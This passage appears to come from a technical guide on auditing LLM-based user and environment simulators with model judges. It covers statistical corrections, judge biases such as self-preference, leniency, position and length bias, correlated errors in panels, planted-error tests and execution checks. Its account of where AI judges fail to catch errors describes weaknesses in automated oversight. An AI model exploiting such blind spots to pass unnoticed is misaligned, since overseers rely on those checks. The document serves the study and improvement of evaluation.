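A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best weight depends on how closely those verdicts track the human labels, and is about 0.28 for the refund-desk judge.

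Arawjo gives a formula for how much a judge adds to a set of human labels. The gain depends on the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, which runs from 0 for a useless judge to 1 for a perfect one. At 0.4, each human label is as informative as about 1.5 labels without the judge. Arawjo considers a judge worth using at 0.4 or above and too poor to use below 0.2. The refund-desk judge scores 0.27, so 600 labels with it would be as informative as about 760 without it. The two-group design gains more from the same judge because people spend their time on the turns most likely to contain errors.

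Arawjo's software does not report results based on fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is far too low for checking a good simulator. If 2% of turns are wrong, 15 random turns have a 74% chance of containing no errors.

PPI also depends on how people choose which turns to label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of PPI in AI evaluation assume that earlier results don't influence this choice. If a developer finds an error in one scenario and then labels more turns from that scenario, this assumption is false, and the estimated error rate will probably be too high.

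### Constrained maximum likelihood

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose another way to get more out of a small number of labels. Their method treats the true error rate and the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) as three unknowns, and searches for the combination that makes the observed data most probable.

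Each turn contributes a probability to that calculation. For example, the probability that a labelled turn is an error the judge caught is the true rate multiplied by the sensitivity. For an unlabelled turn, the probability of a flag is the observed rate in the Rogan–Gladen equation. Chen and colleagues showed that, with no limits on the three unknowns, this search is about as precise as PPI++ when samples are large.

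Shen and colleagues add limits, calculated from the human labels, on the sensitivity and false-alarm rate. They use 75% credible intervals, which means that, given the labels and no other information, each rate has a 75% probability of lying within its range. If the judge flagged 10 of the 12 errors and 17 of the 588 correct turns in the refund desk's random sample of 600, the method would allow only a sensitivity between about 66% and 90% and a false-alarm rate between about 2.3% and 3.9%.

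The limits matter most when the labelled and unlabelled turns seem to give different results. If the judge flagged 7% of the unlabelled turns, the simulator might have made more errors there, or the judge might raise more false alarms than the labelled sample suggests. The limits cap how much of the increase the method can attribute to false alarms.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets. In one, they estimated how often a small model misclassified online comments as toxic or harmless. In the other, they estimated how often a model gave unsafe answers. They measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value. Constrained maximum likelihood reduced this error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A second version, which grouped items by the judge's confidence and estimated the rates separately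 in each group, reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

A 9% reduction is roughly equivalent to labelling 10% more turns, so the basic method is a modest improvement. The 30% reduction is equivalent to labelling about 40% more, which could justify the extra work. But neither test involved simulated users, so it is hard to say whether the gains would be the same with them.

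The method assumes that every label is yes or no, that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same source, and that the judge's true error rates fall within the limits. If the limits are wrong, they bias the result. Shen and colleagues' analysis covers the simpler case where developers set the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate to single values. In that case, collecting more data doesn't remove the bias, which depends mostly on the false-alarm rate when errors are rare. With 2% of turns wrong, a mistake in the false-alarm rate biases the result 49 times as much as an equal mistake in the sensitivity. The analysis doesn't cover limits calculated from the same labels that the method reuses, although this worked well in their tests.

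### When a correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as *Youden's J*. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags correct and incorrect turns equally often. At the refund desk J is 0.77, so if the observed rate is off by one percentage point, the corrected rate is off by 1.3 points. For a judge with sensitivity 0.20 and specificity 0.90, J is 0.10, and the same one-point error puts the corrected rate off by 10 points.

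Chen and colleagues found J values between 0.14 and 0.46 when GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted people's votes on Chatbot Arena. With human labels for 10% of the votes, the Rogan–Gladen intervals spanned 76% to 96% of the range from 0 to 1, which made them almost useless. The PPI++ intervals were about a third as wide. When a judge is poor, PPI++ gives it little weight and relies mainly on the human labels.

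The Rogan–Gladen correction can also give a negative error rate, when the judge flags a smaller share of turns than its estimated false-alarm rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* replaces negative results with zero, but a reader could easily take "0%" to mean there are no errors, so it is better to report the upper end of the confidence interval as well.

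If the judge flags nothing, the formula can't produce a positive rate. This happened with the ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied, whose quality gate passed every conversation. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but the software didn't use those notes when deciding which conversations passed. Developers should therefore check that the final count includes the judge's verdicts. The two-group design would still have worked, because people would have found defects in the random sample of unflagged conversations.

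Reusing a correction on a second simulator can give the wrong error rate. Suppose the shop tries a chattier simulator which also gets 2% of its turns wrong. The judge still catches 80% of the errors, but it now flags 5% of the correct turns because it misclassifies some of the small talk as invented facts. In total, it flags 6.5% of turns. If the developers apply the old specificity of 0.97, they get a corrected error rate of 4.5% and wrongly conclude that the new simulator makes errors more than twice as often as the first.

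*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The correct answers were known, so Fiedler could check every estimate of the difference in accuracy between the models. On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table gives the results for one of the judges, Mistral Large.

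| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same correction for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate correction for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made an already wrong estimate worse, and the error wasn't apparent from its interval. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so no single correction could work for both. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

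Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. A large difference is a good reason not to use the same correction for both models, but a small one doesn't make it safe to do so. On the mathematics questions, the models were almost tied, and the difference in J could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded the true gap.

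Rogan–Gladen does have an advantage when the simulator's error rate changes but the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues showed that it remains unbiased in that case, while PPI becomes biased if developers reuse old labels. Reusing the group rates from the two-group design fails for the same reason, because the share of flags that are right depends on how many errors the simulator makes.

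The safest way to compare two simulators is to label a fresh set of flagged and unflagged turns for each. This doubles the labeling work, but applying the same correction to both simulators can reverse their ranking, and developers would need labels from both to detect that.

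## Known biases of model judges

Model judges have biases that depend on who wrote the text, how it reads and how the developers phrased the question. For example, Fiedler's judge graded Qwen's answers much more reliably than Gemma's. Collecting more transcripts doesn't average these biases out.

### Favouring its own model or family

Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that models recognise their own writing and favour it. This bias is hard to measure because a judge that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones.

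*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers with the models' names hidden. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed it. All eight judges favoured their own answers, and showing the names weakened the effect only slightly. When the models instead played doctors talking to a simulated patient, the bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions. The judges graded only the doctor's side, so these results don't directly measure bias towards a simulator.

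Yes-or-no verdicts are closer to what an audit needs than rankings are. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), five models answered 3,800 medical questions and then marked the answers as correct or incorrect. Four passed their own answers more often than judges from other families passed those same answers, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, passed its own answers 4.4 points less often than the other judges did. General leniency could explain part of the higher pass rates, because a lenient judge passes too many answers from every model, including itself, but it can't explain the result for rankings, where a judge can't move every answer up.

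Model judges also tend to favor answers from other models in their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of open models and never let a judge see its own output. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from the judge in the same family than from the others. A likely reason is that same-family text is more familiar to the judge. On average, the judge models gave each token (a word or part of a word) of same-family text about twice the probability they gave to other text, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues treat this as an association, not proof of the cause. A smaller test by DeShong and colleagues detected no family bias.

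In an audit, a judge related to the simulator will probably miss some of the simulator's errors and make it look better than a rival. Narrow questions may not prevent this. Pombal and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Ansari and colleagues, found that self-preference persisted even with objective yes-or-no criteria. Mehri and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini as the simulated user, the assistant and the judge in their validation. A simulator and judge can also be related when their model names differ. For example, if the refund shop trains a Qwen simulator on conversations that a GPT model wrote, the simulator's style may resemble a GPT judge's own.

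To test for the bias, developers can have judges from two families read the turns of two simulators. These flag rates are invented:

| | Qwen judge | Mistral judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen simulator | 4% | 6% |
| Mistral simulator | 7% | 5% |

Each judge flags turns by the model from its own family 2 points less often than the other judge does. If the Qwen judge had flagged fewer turns in both rows, general leniency would be the more likely explanation.

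### Errors that the judge and the simulator share

A judge can also miss an error because it would have made the same one. Suppose the simulated Mara Lind writes, "The lid is cracked, so it leaks when I pour." Her scenario doesn't mention a leak. The simulator probably added it because cracked lids often leak, and a judge with the same expectation can easily miss the addition. If the shop treats leaking electrical goods as a safety matter, the agent will follow a different procedure.

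Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models by how much more their answers, including wrong ones, overlap than expected from their accuracy. Nine model judges, given no answer key, then graded free-text answers to exam questions. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' actual accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

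Those judges could rely only on their own knowledge. A judge of simulated customers can also check the scenario, which should protect it from shared mistakes about details such as an order number. The scenario helps less where it is vague or leaves something out, as with plausible additions and requests the customer never makes.

Choosing a judge with a different design may not help much, because judges of different designs can make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language-model judges with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They took the 84 verdicts on which one decision model, Jev, was most confidently wrong according to human labels. Three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) judged the same items and repeated Jev's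 wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). Independent errors would have produced about 50%. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the language models repeated the wrong answer in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with 48% expected from independent errors.

Some of these "errors" may be due to the labels. Among items rated by several people, most of Jev's confident errors were on ones the raters disagreed about. The raters may also have followed conventions missing from the written criteria. Still, on all seven sets of graded items, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, so a second judge's agreement is weak evidence that the first was right.

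Human readers are the main safeguard against blind spots that the judge and simulator share. The two-group design still works in that case because people read some of the turns that the judge passed. If people label errors from simulators in different model families, the labels would also show whether the judge catches fewer errors from its own family.

### Leniency

A lenient judge reliably passes correct items but also passes many wrong ones. *Judging the Judges* (2024) estimated that, when not following their criteria, GPT-4 marks answers "correct" 69% of the time and Llama 2 70B does so 99% of the time.

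Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found a stronger effect on a harder task. Fourteen models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students and then judged one another's feedback. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. The judges typically recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, most judges still had high overall accuracy.

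The number of flags may not reveal this problem. The refund-desk judge flags 136 of 3,000 turns and finds 48 of the 60 errors. A judge that caught 25% of errors and wrongly flagged 4% of correct turns would flag about 133 turns but find only 15 errors.

Not all model judges are lenient. Rao and Callison-Burch found that their language-model judges gave lower grades than people did on six of seven sets of items. One of the judges that DeShong and colleagues tested raised hallucination flags that no other judge supported.

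Giving model judges the option to answer "uncertain" may do little to help. In the study by Philipp and colleagues, the median doctor declined to judge about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine model judges declined at most 0.51% of the time overall, and two of the strongest never did.

How well current models detect false or unsupported statements depends heavily on the task. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5-mini judged 100 short answers to trivia questions and disagreed with the majority of five people only once. GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the same verdict on 97.7% of a similar set. Checking an order number is probably about as easy as judging these answers. Deciding whether a customer revealed a fault too early is more like judging the programming feedback in Jain and colleagues' study, though newer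 models may do better at that than the ones they tested.

Models also add unsupported claims when they write from a source document. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading companies did so at rates of 6.5% to 19.2% in October 2026. Those rates are for writing rather than checking, but a judge may also add unsupported claims when it writes explanations, which is another reason to require an exact quotation for each flag.

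### Long and fluent text

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave early evidence of length bias. It tested model judges on 23 answers lengthened with repeated list items that added no information. Two of the judges rated the longer version as better 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

The largest recent study, by Norman and colleagues, found very little length bias. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges and calculated the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's choice. It was below 0.011 for every judge. They describe work from 2023 as attributing 20% to 40% of the variation in verdicts to length. A correlation across ordinary answers isn't directly comparable with the result of a padding attack. Norman and colleagues also used a single prompt and turned off the models' reasoning, and they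 caution against assuming that the bias has gone.

Length bias persists in some settings. According to Ansari and colleagues, Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) found that some judges gave high scores to long medical answers even when the answers belonged to unrelated questions. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases, including length, and found that even strong judges remained highly susceptible to several.

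Fluency is harder to separate from quality. Wataoka and colleagues (2025), also cited by Ansari and colleagues, found that model judges rated predictable text higher than people did. This may be the same preference for familiar text that Awuni and colleagues measured.

Length and fluency should have little effect on the verdict when the judge only has to decide whether the customer gave the wrong order number. They matter more when the judge grades how natural a message sounds, because it may score a polished paragraph higher than the short, careless message a real customer would send. A simple test is to add a redundant sentence to some messages and see whether the verdicts change.

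### The order of two transcripts

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor the text in one position, either first or second. It affects an audit only when the judge compares two simulators side by side.

Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far each judge's choices departed from an even split between the two positions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias, at 0.002. Qwen 3 8B had the most, at 0.192, so it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Yet its verdicts were the most repeatable of any judge, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 (1 is perfect). Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

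These results are compatible because a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdicts on every run. Running a judge twice on the same input measures how random its verdicts are but can't detect a consistent bias.

The judges that Awuni and colleagues tested were less stable, naming a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. A judge choosing at random would do so in half of pairs, so the higher rate means that the order influenced the choice.

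If an old simulator were always shown in the position that Qwen 3 8B prefers, it could win 69% of comparisons against an equally good new one. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the winner changes. This removes the advantage, but it also discards any real preference the judge had in those pairs.

### The wording of the prompt

Rewording a prompt can change a judge's verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items and compared the agreement between their verdicts when the prompt was reworded with the agreement when it was repeated unchanged. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task that used an ordered scale and by no more than 0.057 on the others, which is another reason to avoid scales in an audit. In a much smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini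 preferred the same answer under two equivalent prompts on 8 of 10 questions.

A model judge's verdicts depend heavily on how strict its prompt is. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) replaced a strict safety rule with a lenient one, which changed between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the model. Nearly all of the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe". This isn't a defect, since the judges were following their instructions, but it shows that a few words in the prompt can greatly change an error rate. The error rate from an audit that counts every invented detail therefore can't be compared with the rate from one that counts only clear errors.

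Developers can write three versions of the judge's prompt with the same meaning, run all three on a sample of transcripts and report the range of error rates. They should choose the final version by its agreement with human labels, because otherwise they may be tempted to keep the wording that gives the lowest error rate.

### Is a stronger judge a better one?

Stronger models are usually more accurate judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges on 400 pairs of answers with known labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy, compared with 66% for five open models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o's kappa on JudgeBench was 0.309, while Norman and colleagues measured 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6.

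A stronger model should also be better at judging long scenarios, where finding an omission means comparing every request with the whole conversation. The larger Qwen3 model did far better than the smaller one on Teja and colleagues' long booking tasks, which use some of the same skills as judging.

Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can more than halve the number of human labels needed (cited in Kohli, 2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*).

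Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, which is the main argument against relying on a stronger model as the judge. Hossain and colleagues saw the same pattern. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.56 for the three leading models, even though they came from different companies, and 0.20 for the five small ones.

The strong judges still shared fewer errors in absolute terms. Two strong judges with an error rate of 8% and an error correlation of 0.56 are both wrong on about 5% of items, while two weak judges with an error rate of 34% and a correlation of 0.20 are both wrong on about 16%. Because of the higher correlation, a second strong judge doesn't provide independent confirmation, but this doesn't justify choosing a weak judge instead.

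For simulator audits, the more relevant figure may be the error correlation between a leading model and a small open one, which was only 0.07. This suggests that a strong judge and a small simulator make the same errors less often than two leading models do. The evidence is indirect because Hossain and colleagues compared the models as judges. A small simulator trained on a leading model's conversations could also be more similar to that model. The risk of shared errors is greater when the simulator is itself a leading model.

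Using a stronger judge also doesn't remove every bias. GPT-5.4 had more position bias than GPT-4o in Norman and colleagues' tests (0.083 against 0.045), and it agreed poorly with people on hallucination in the ARGUS validation. When Rao and Callison-Burch replaced their judges with each company's more expensive model, the new judges repeated 94.8% of Jev's most confident errors. A stronger judge is still the better starting choice, especially for a small simulator, but developers have to check it on their own transcripts.

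### Judges from other families, and panels

Using a judge from another model family is easy and reduces bias towards the judge's own family. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) used a Qwen judge to train a simulator and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to evaluate it. Using a different judge for evaluation also makes it less likely that the simulator scores well only because it was trained to satisfy that judge. Changing the judge's family doesn't remove errors that different families share.

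A panel of several judges has the same limitation. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation *r*, the panel gives about as much information as this number of independent judges:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This task is similar to checking whether a scenario supports a customer's statement. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data. The table compares these panels with three that Hossain and colleagues tested.

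| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading and small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item. People had disagreed about many of the items, so the right answers to some of the 51 may be debatable. Even so, when the judges were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time.

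The evidence on whether panels improve accuracy is mixed. Kohli's panel matched its best member on one dataset and did worse on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Philipp and colleagues' best panel performed almost identically to its best member. In *SynthAVE*, however, the panel beat every individual judge. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the most accurate majority vote came from the three leading models alone on one dataset and from the mixed panel on the other.

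Majority voting is a poor way to combine judges' verdicts when errors are rare and judges are lenient. With the 14 judges that Jain and colleagues tested, a majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever at least four judges objected still caught only 30.9%, while passing 95.5% of the valid feedback. The researchers needed human labels to find that threshold.

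A cheap judge can also handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a stronger one. Rao and Callison-Burch found that this usually cut the cost by more than half without losing accuracy. It rarely improved accuracy much, because the two judges tended to make the same confident mistakes. In an audit, the best use of several judges is probably to have people read every turn on which the judges disagree, along with a random sample of the turns all the judges passed.

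### Planted errors

Developers can test a judge by taking transcripts that people have found to be correct, inserting one error into each of some of them, and running the judge on the whole set. The share of inserted errors it catches is its sensitivity, and the share of unchanged transcripts it flags is its false alarm rate.

Planting errors for the judge to find takes much less labeling than looking for real ones. If 2% of turns are wrong, people have to label about 5,000 turns to find 100 errors. If developers plant 100 errors and the judge catches 80, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity to errors of that kind is 71% to 87%.

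The simplest method is to use a program to corrupt the text. *BabelJudge* (2026) changes numbers, removes names, and reorders, cuts or repeats sentences. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines edits that reverse the meaning, which should change the verdict, with paraphrases and formatting changes, which should not.

Testing a judge on obvious errors makes it look better than it is. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) uses subtler errors in legal claims, altering small factual or logical details while keeping the style plausible and part of the claim true. A similar test for a simulated customer seeking a refund could change "the lid was cracked" to "the lid arrived with a crack and the base was scratched".

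Another method changes the reference instead of the text. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a model picks one value that the right answer depends on and rewrites it in every source passage, which makes the original answer wrong. If the simulated user Mara wrote "It arrived on 3 May", developers could change the date to 9 May in the scenario, the tool results and the agent's messages. Her sentence would then be an error in the simulator's own style, with no sign of editing.

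Planted errors can reveal when a judge's verdicts barely depend on its criteria. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Mistral-7B wrote pairs of replies, one meant to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in the right direction for only 186 of 493 pairs (37.7%). It gave both replies the same verdict in 219 pairs and changed its verdict in the wrong direction in 88.

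The main weakness of testing a judge with planted errors is that they may differ from real ones. A simulator's real errors are statements that were plausible to the language model that wrote them, and a similar judge is most likely to miss errors of this kind. Using a model to write the planted errors doesn't solve this, because it may not produce the errors that models overlook. Omissions have to be planted separately, for example by deleting the turn in which the customer refuses store credit.

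A judge's measured sensitivity also depends on the mix of errors in the test. Suppose a judge catches 95% of planted wrong order numbers and 40% of planted early disclosures. If the test has equal numbers of each, its sensitivity is 67.5%. If four out of five real errors are early disclosures, the same catch rates give a sensitivity of 51%. Developers should therefore report the catch rate for each criterion and use human labels to estimate how common each kind of error is. A low catch rate on planted errors is good evidence that the judge can't check that criterion, but a high rate shows only that it can catch errors similar to the planted ones.

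## Checking an environment simulator against real code

A user simulator can phrase the same request in many acceptable ways, so checking it takes judgement. An environment simulator has far fewer acceptable outputs. If the agent looks up order 48213, for example, the correct result depends only on the shop's database and the lookup tool's code. Developers who can run that code can do an *execution check*, which compares the real result with the simulator's.

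A tool that already runs may still need a simulator for training, which can take hundreds of thousands of calls. The real system may be too slow or expensive for that many calls, or its actions may be irreversible. An audit needs only a few hundred calls, so it may still be practical to run one against the real system.

### Comparing the message and the state

An execution check has five steps:

1. Save the state before the action, such as every record in the shop's database.
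2. Run the real tool on a copy of that state, and save its message and the new state.
3. Give the simulator the same starting state and the same action.
4. Apply the changes the simulator predicts to a second copy.
5. Compare the two messages and, separately, the two states.

The simulator and the real code have to start from the same state, because a simulator that has no record of a customer will fail for lack of data even if its logic is sound. For recorded calls to real applications, *MCP-Persona* (2026) describes inferring the application's starting state from each recording and loading it into the simulator.

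At the refund desk, suppose the agent correctly calls a tool to refund $38 on order 48213.

| | Before | After the real tool | After the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the agent | | "Refund issued" | "Refund issued" |
| Order status | Delivered | Refunded | Refunded |
| Refundable balance | $38 | $0 | $38 |

The simulator returns the right message but does not reduce the balance. A judge that reads only the transcript will miss the error, because the call and the reply both look correct. A test that compares the final database with the correct one will then fail an agent that did everything right. If the conversation continues, the agent may look up the order, find $38 still refundable and pay the customer twice.

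Some simulators keep no separate database and generate each result from the conversation so far. Developers can check such a simulator by following each action that changes a record with a call that reads it, then comparing the result with what the real code returns.

### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

In an early check against code, *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on predicting the next state in 31 small text games, whose code could compute the result of any action. When something should have changed, GPT-4 got the whole state right at most 59.9% of the time.

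GPT-4 was better at predicting the direct effects of an action, such as a tap turning on (77.1% at best), than the consequences that followed from the game's rules, such as a cup in the sink filling with water (49.7%). Wang and colleagues point out that a simulator that is 59.9% accurate per step would have less than a 1% chance of getting ten steps in a row right.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on seven newer models, using 400 tool calls from 167 environments. The environments came from *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026), in which language models wrote each database and its tools as a Python program. Each model received the full starting state, the call and the tool's source code, and had to predict the message and list every change to the state. This is easier than simulating a whole conversation, because the model doesn't have to remember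 what earlier actions changed.

The table gives the share of calls for which the predicted state was completely right. The last row is for a small model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task.

| Model | No change (100 calls) | 1–2 changes (50) | 3–6 changes (200) | 7–12 changes (50) | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 22% | 8.5% | 4% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 46% | 17% | 24% | 42.3% |
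| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 40% | 17.5% | 26% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 48% | 17.5% | 18% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 40% | 12% | 16% | 37.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 50% | 16% | 22% | 41.8% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 44% | 14% | 28% | 41.0% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B | 99% | 58% | 23.5% | 12% | 45.3% |

The models were almost perfect when nothing should change but usually wrong when several fields should, a drop Liu and colleagues call the "state-change cliff". The overall scores make the drop look smaller than it is, because a simulator that never changed anything would score 25%.

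More changes don't always make a call harder. No model got more than 4% of the calls with five changes right, but several did better with seven. The calls they got right were mostly repetitive, such as marking each day in a range as unavailable, so the models had to work out only one pattern.

Turning on reasoning hardly improved the models' accuracy on calls that change the state, which was then 19% to 25%. Liu and colleagues also built a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes. On this set, accuracy fell from 53–81% for calls with one change to 1–6% for calls with five.

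The mistake in the refund example was common. In calls with three to five changes, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 wrote exactly the right message in 75% to 90% of the cases where they got the state wrong. An audit of the messages alone would have missed those errors.

### Invented rules

Some models rejected valid actions by inventing a rule. In one example, the agent submitted three wildlife observations, which the real tool accepted. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them because they treated valid latitudes, such as 38.75 and 69.3, as invalid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 accepted the observations but stored wrong values.

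In another example, the agent tried to mark a task as completed. The starting state listed the task as "in progress", but DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that it was already complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro replied that the task depended on another unfinished task, and MiniMax-M2.7 replied that the task didn't exist.

These replies are plausible because real software often checks for duplicates, bad coordinates and unfinished dependencies. They are hard for a model judge to catch for the same reason, and because models from different companies can make the same mistake. A judge that sees only the reply "Invalid latitude: 38.75" may know that 38.75 is a valid latitude and catch the error. But if the reply reports an unfinished dependency, the judge needs the task records and the tool's code to tell whether it's true.

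### When the simulator knows more than the judge

The trained simulator has 4 billion parameters, but it scored higher overall than all seven large models. Liu and colleagues trained it on 6,230 examples from environments outside the benchmark. Its lead over Qwen3.5-397B is 12 calls out of 400, which could be chance. The gap is more convincing for calls with one to four changes, where the simulator got 71 of 150 right and the best large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 54. For calls with seven or more changes, the simulator did worse than every large model except DeepSeek-V3.2.

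This undermines the usual reason for choosing a stronger model as the judge. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the small simulator on those 150 calls by working out each new state itself and rejecting any answer that differed. Gemini got only 54 states right, so it would accept at most 54 of the simulator's 71 correct answers and wrongly reject at least 17.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) found this problem in a different setting, where judges answered a question themselves before grading another answer to it. This made them less accurate on the questions they had got wrong, because they used their own wrong answers as the reference.

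A trained simulator doesn't always outperform a general model, though. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on 1,632 tasks in October 2026. Each model received a history of actions and results and had to predict what real code would return for the next action. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 49.6%. Two models trained as simulators placed 15th and 19th, with 14.5% and 5.2%. Liu and colleagues' small model was trained on exactly the kind of prediction their benchmark tests, which probably explains much of its success.

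Even the strongest model failed half the tasks. When an action should also have changed things not named in it, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 34% of the time and the average model 5%. These tasks were especially hard because many depended on something that had happened hundreds of turns earlier, and a single wrong value counted as a failure.

Saban and colleagues also found a judge making this kind of error. They asked GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, to review the reference answers, which came from running the code. Of the 78 answers that people had also rated, Terra gave nine a low mark for consistency with the history, although all six human raters had given them full marks. In five of the nine, it had recalculated a sum, count or code and got a different result from the program. In a simulator audit, those five low marks would be false alarms about correct output.

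### Why a judge may do better than these scores suggest

Exact matching gives no credit for partly correct answers. One call in EnvSimBench verified a one-time password and changed five fields, including a timestamp. Qwen3.5-397B identified all five fields and got four values right, but its timestamp was 34 seconds off, so its answer counted as wrong. GPT-5.4 predicted no changes and received the same score. The messages had a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote the right text but left out the structure the tool puts around it.

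A simulator cannot predict some values, such as the current time or a randomly generated record number. Liu and colleagues found at least one such value in 23% to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4, counting every failure with such a value as correct would raise accuracy on these calls from 19% to about 42%, so most would still be wrong.

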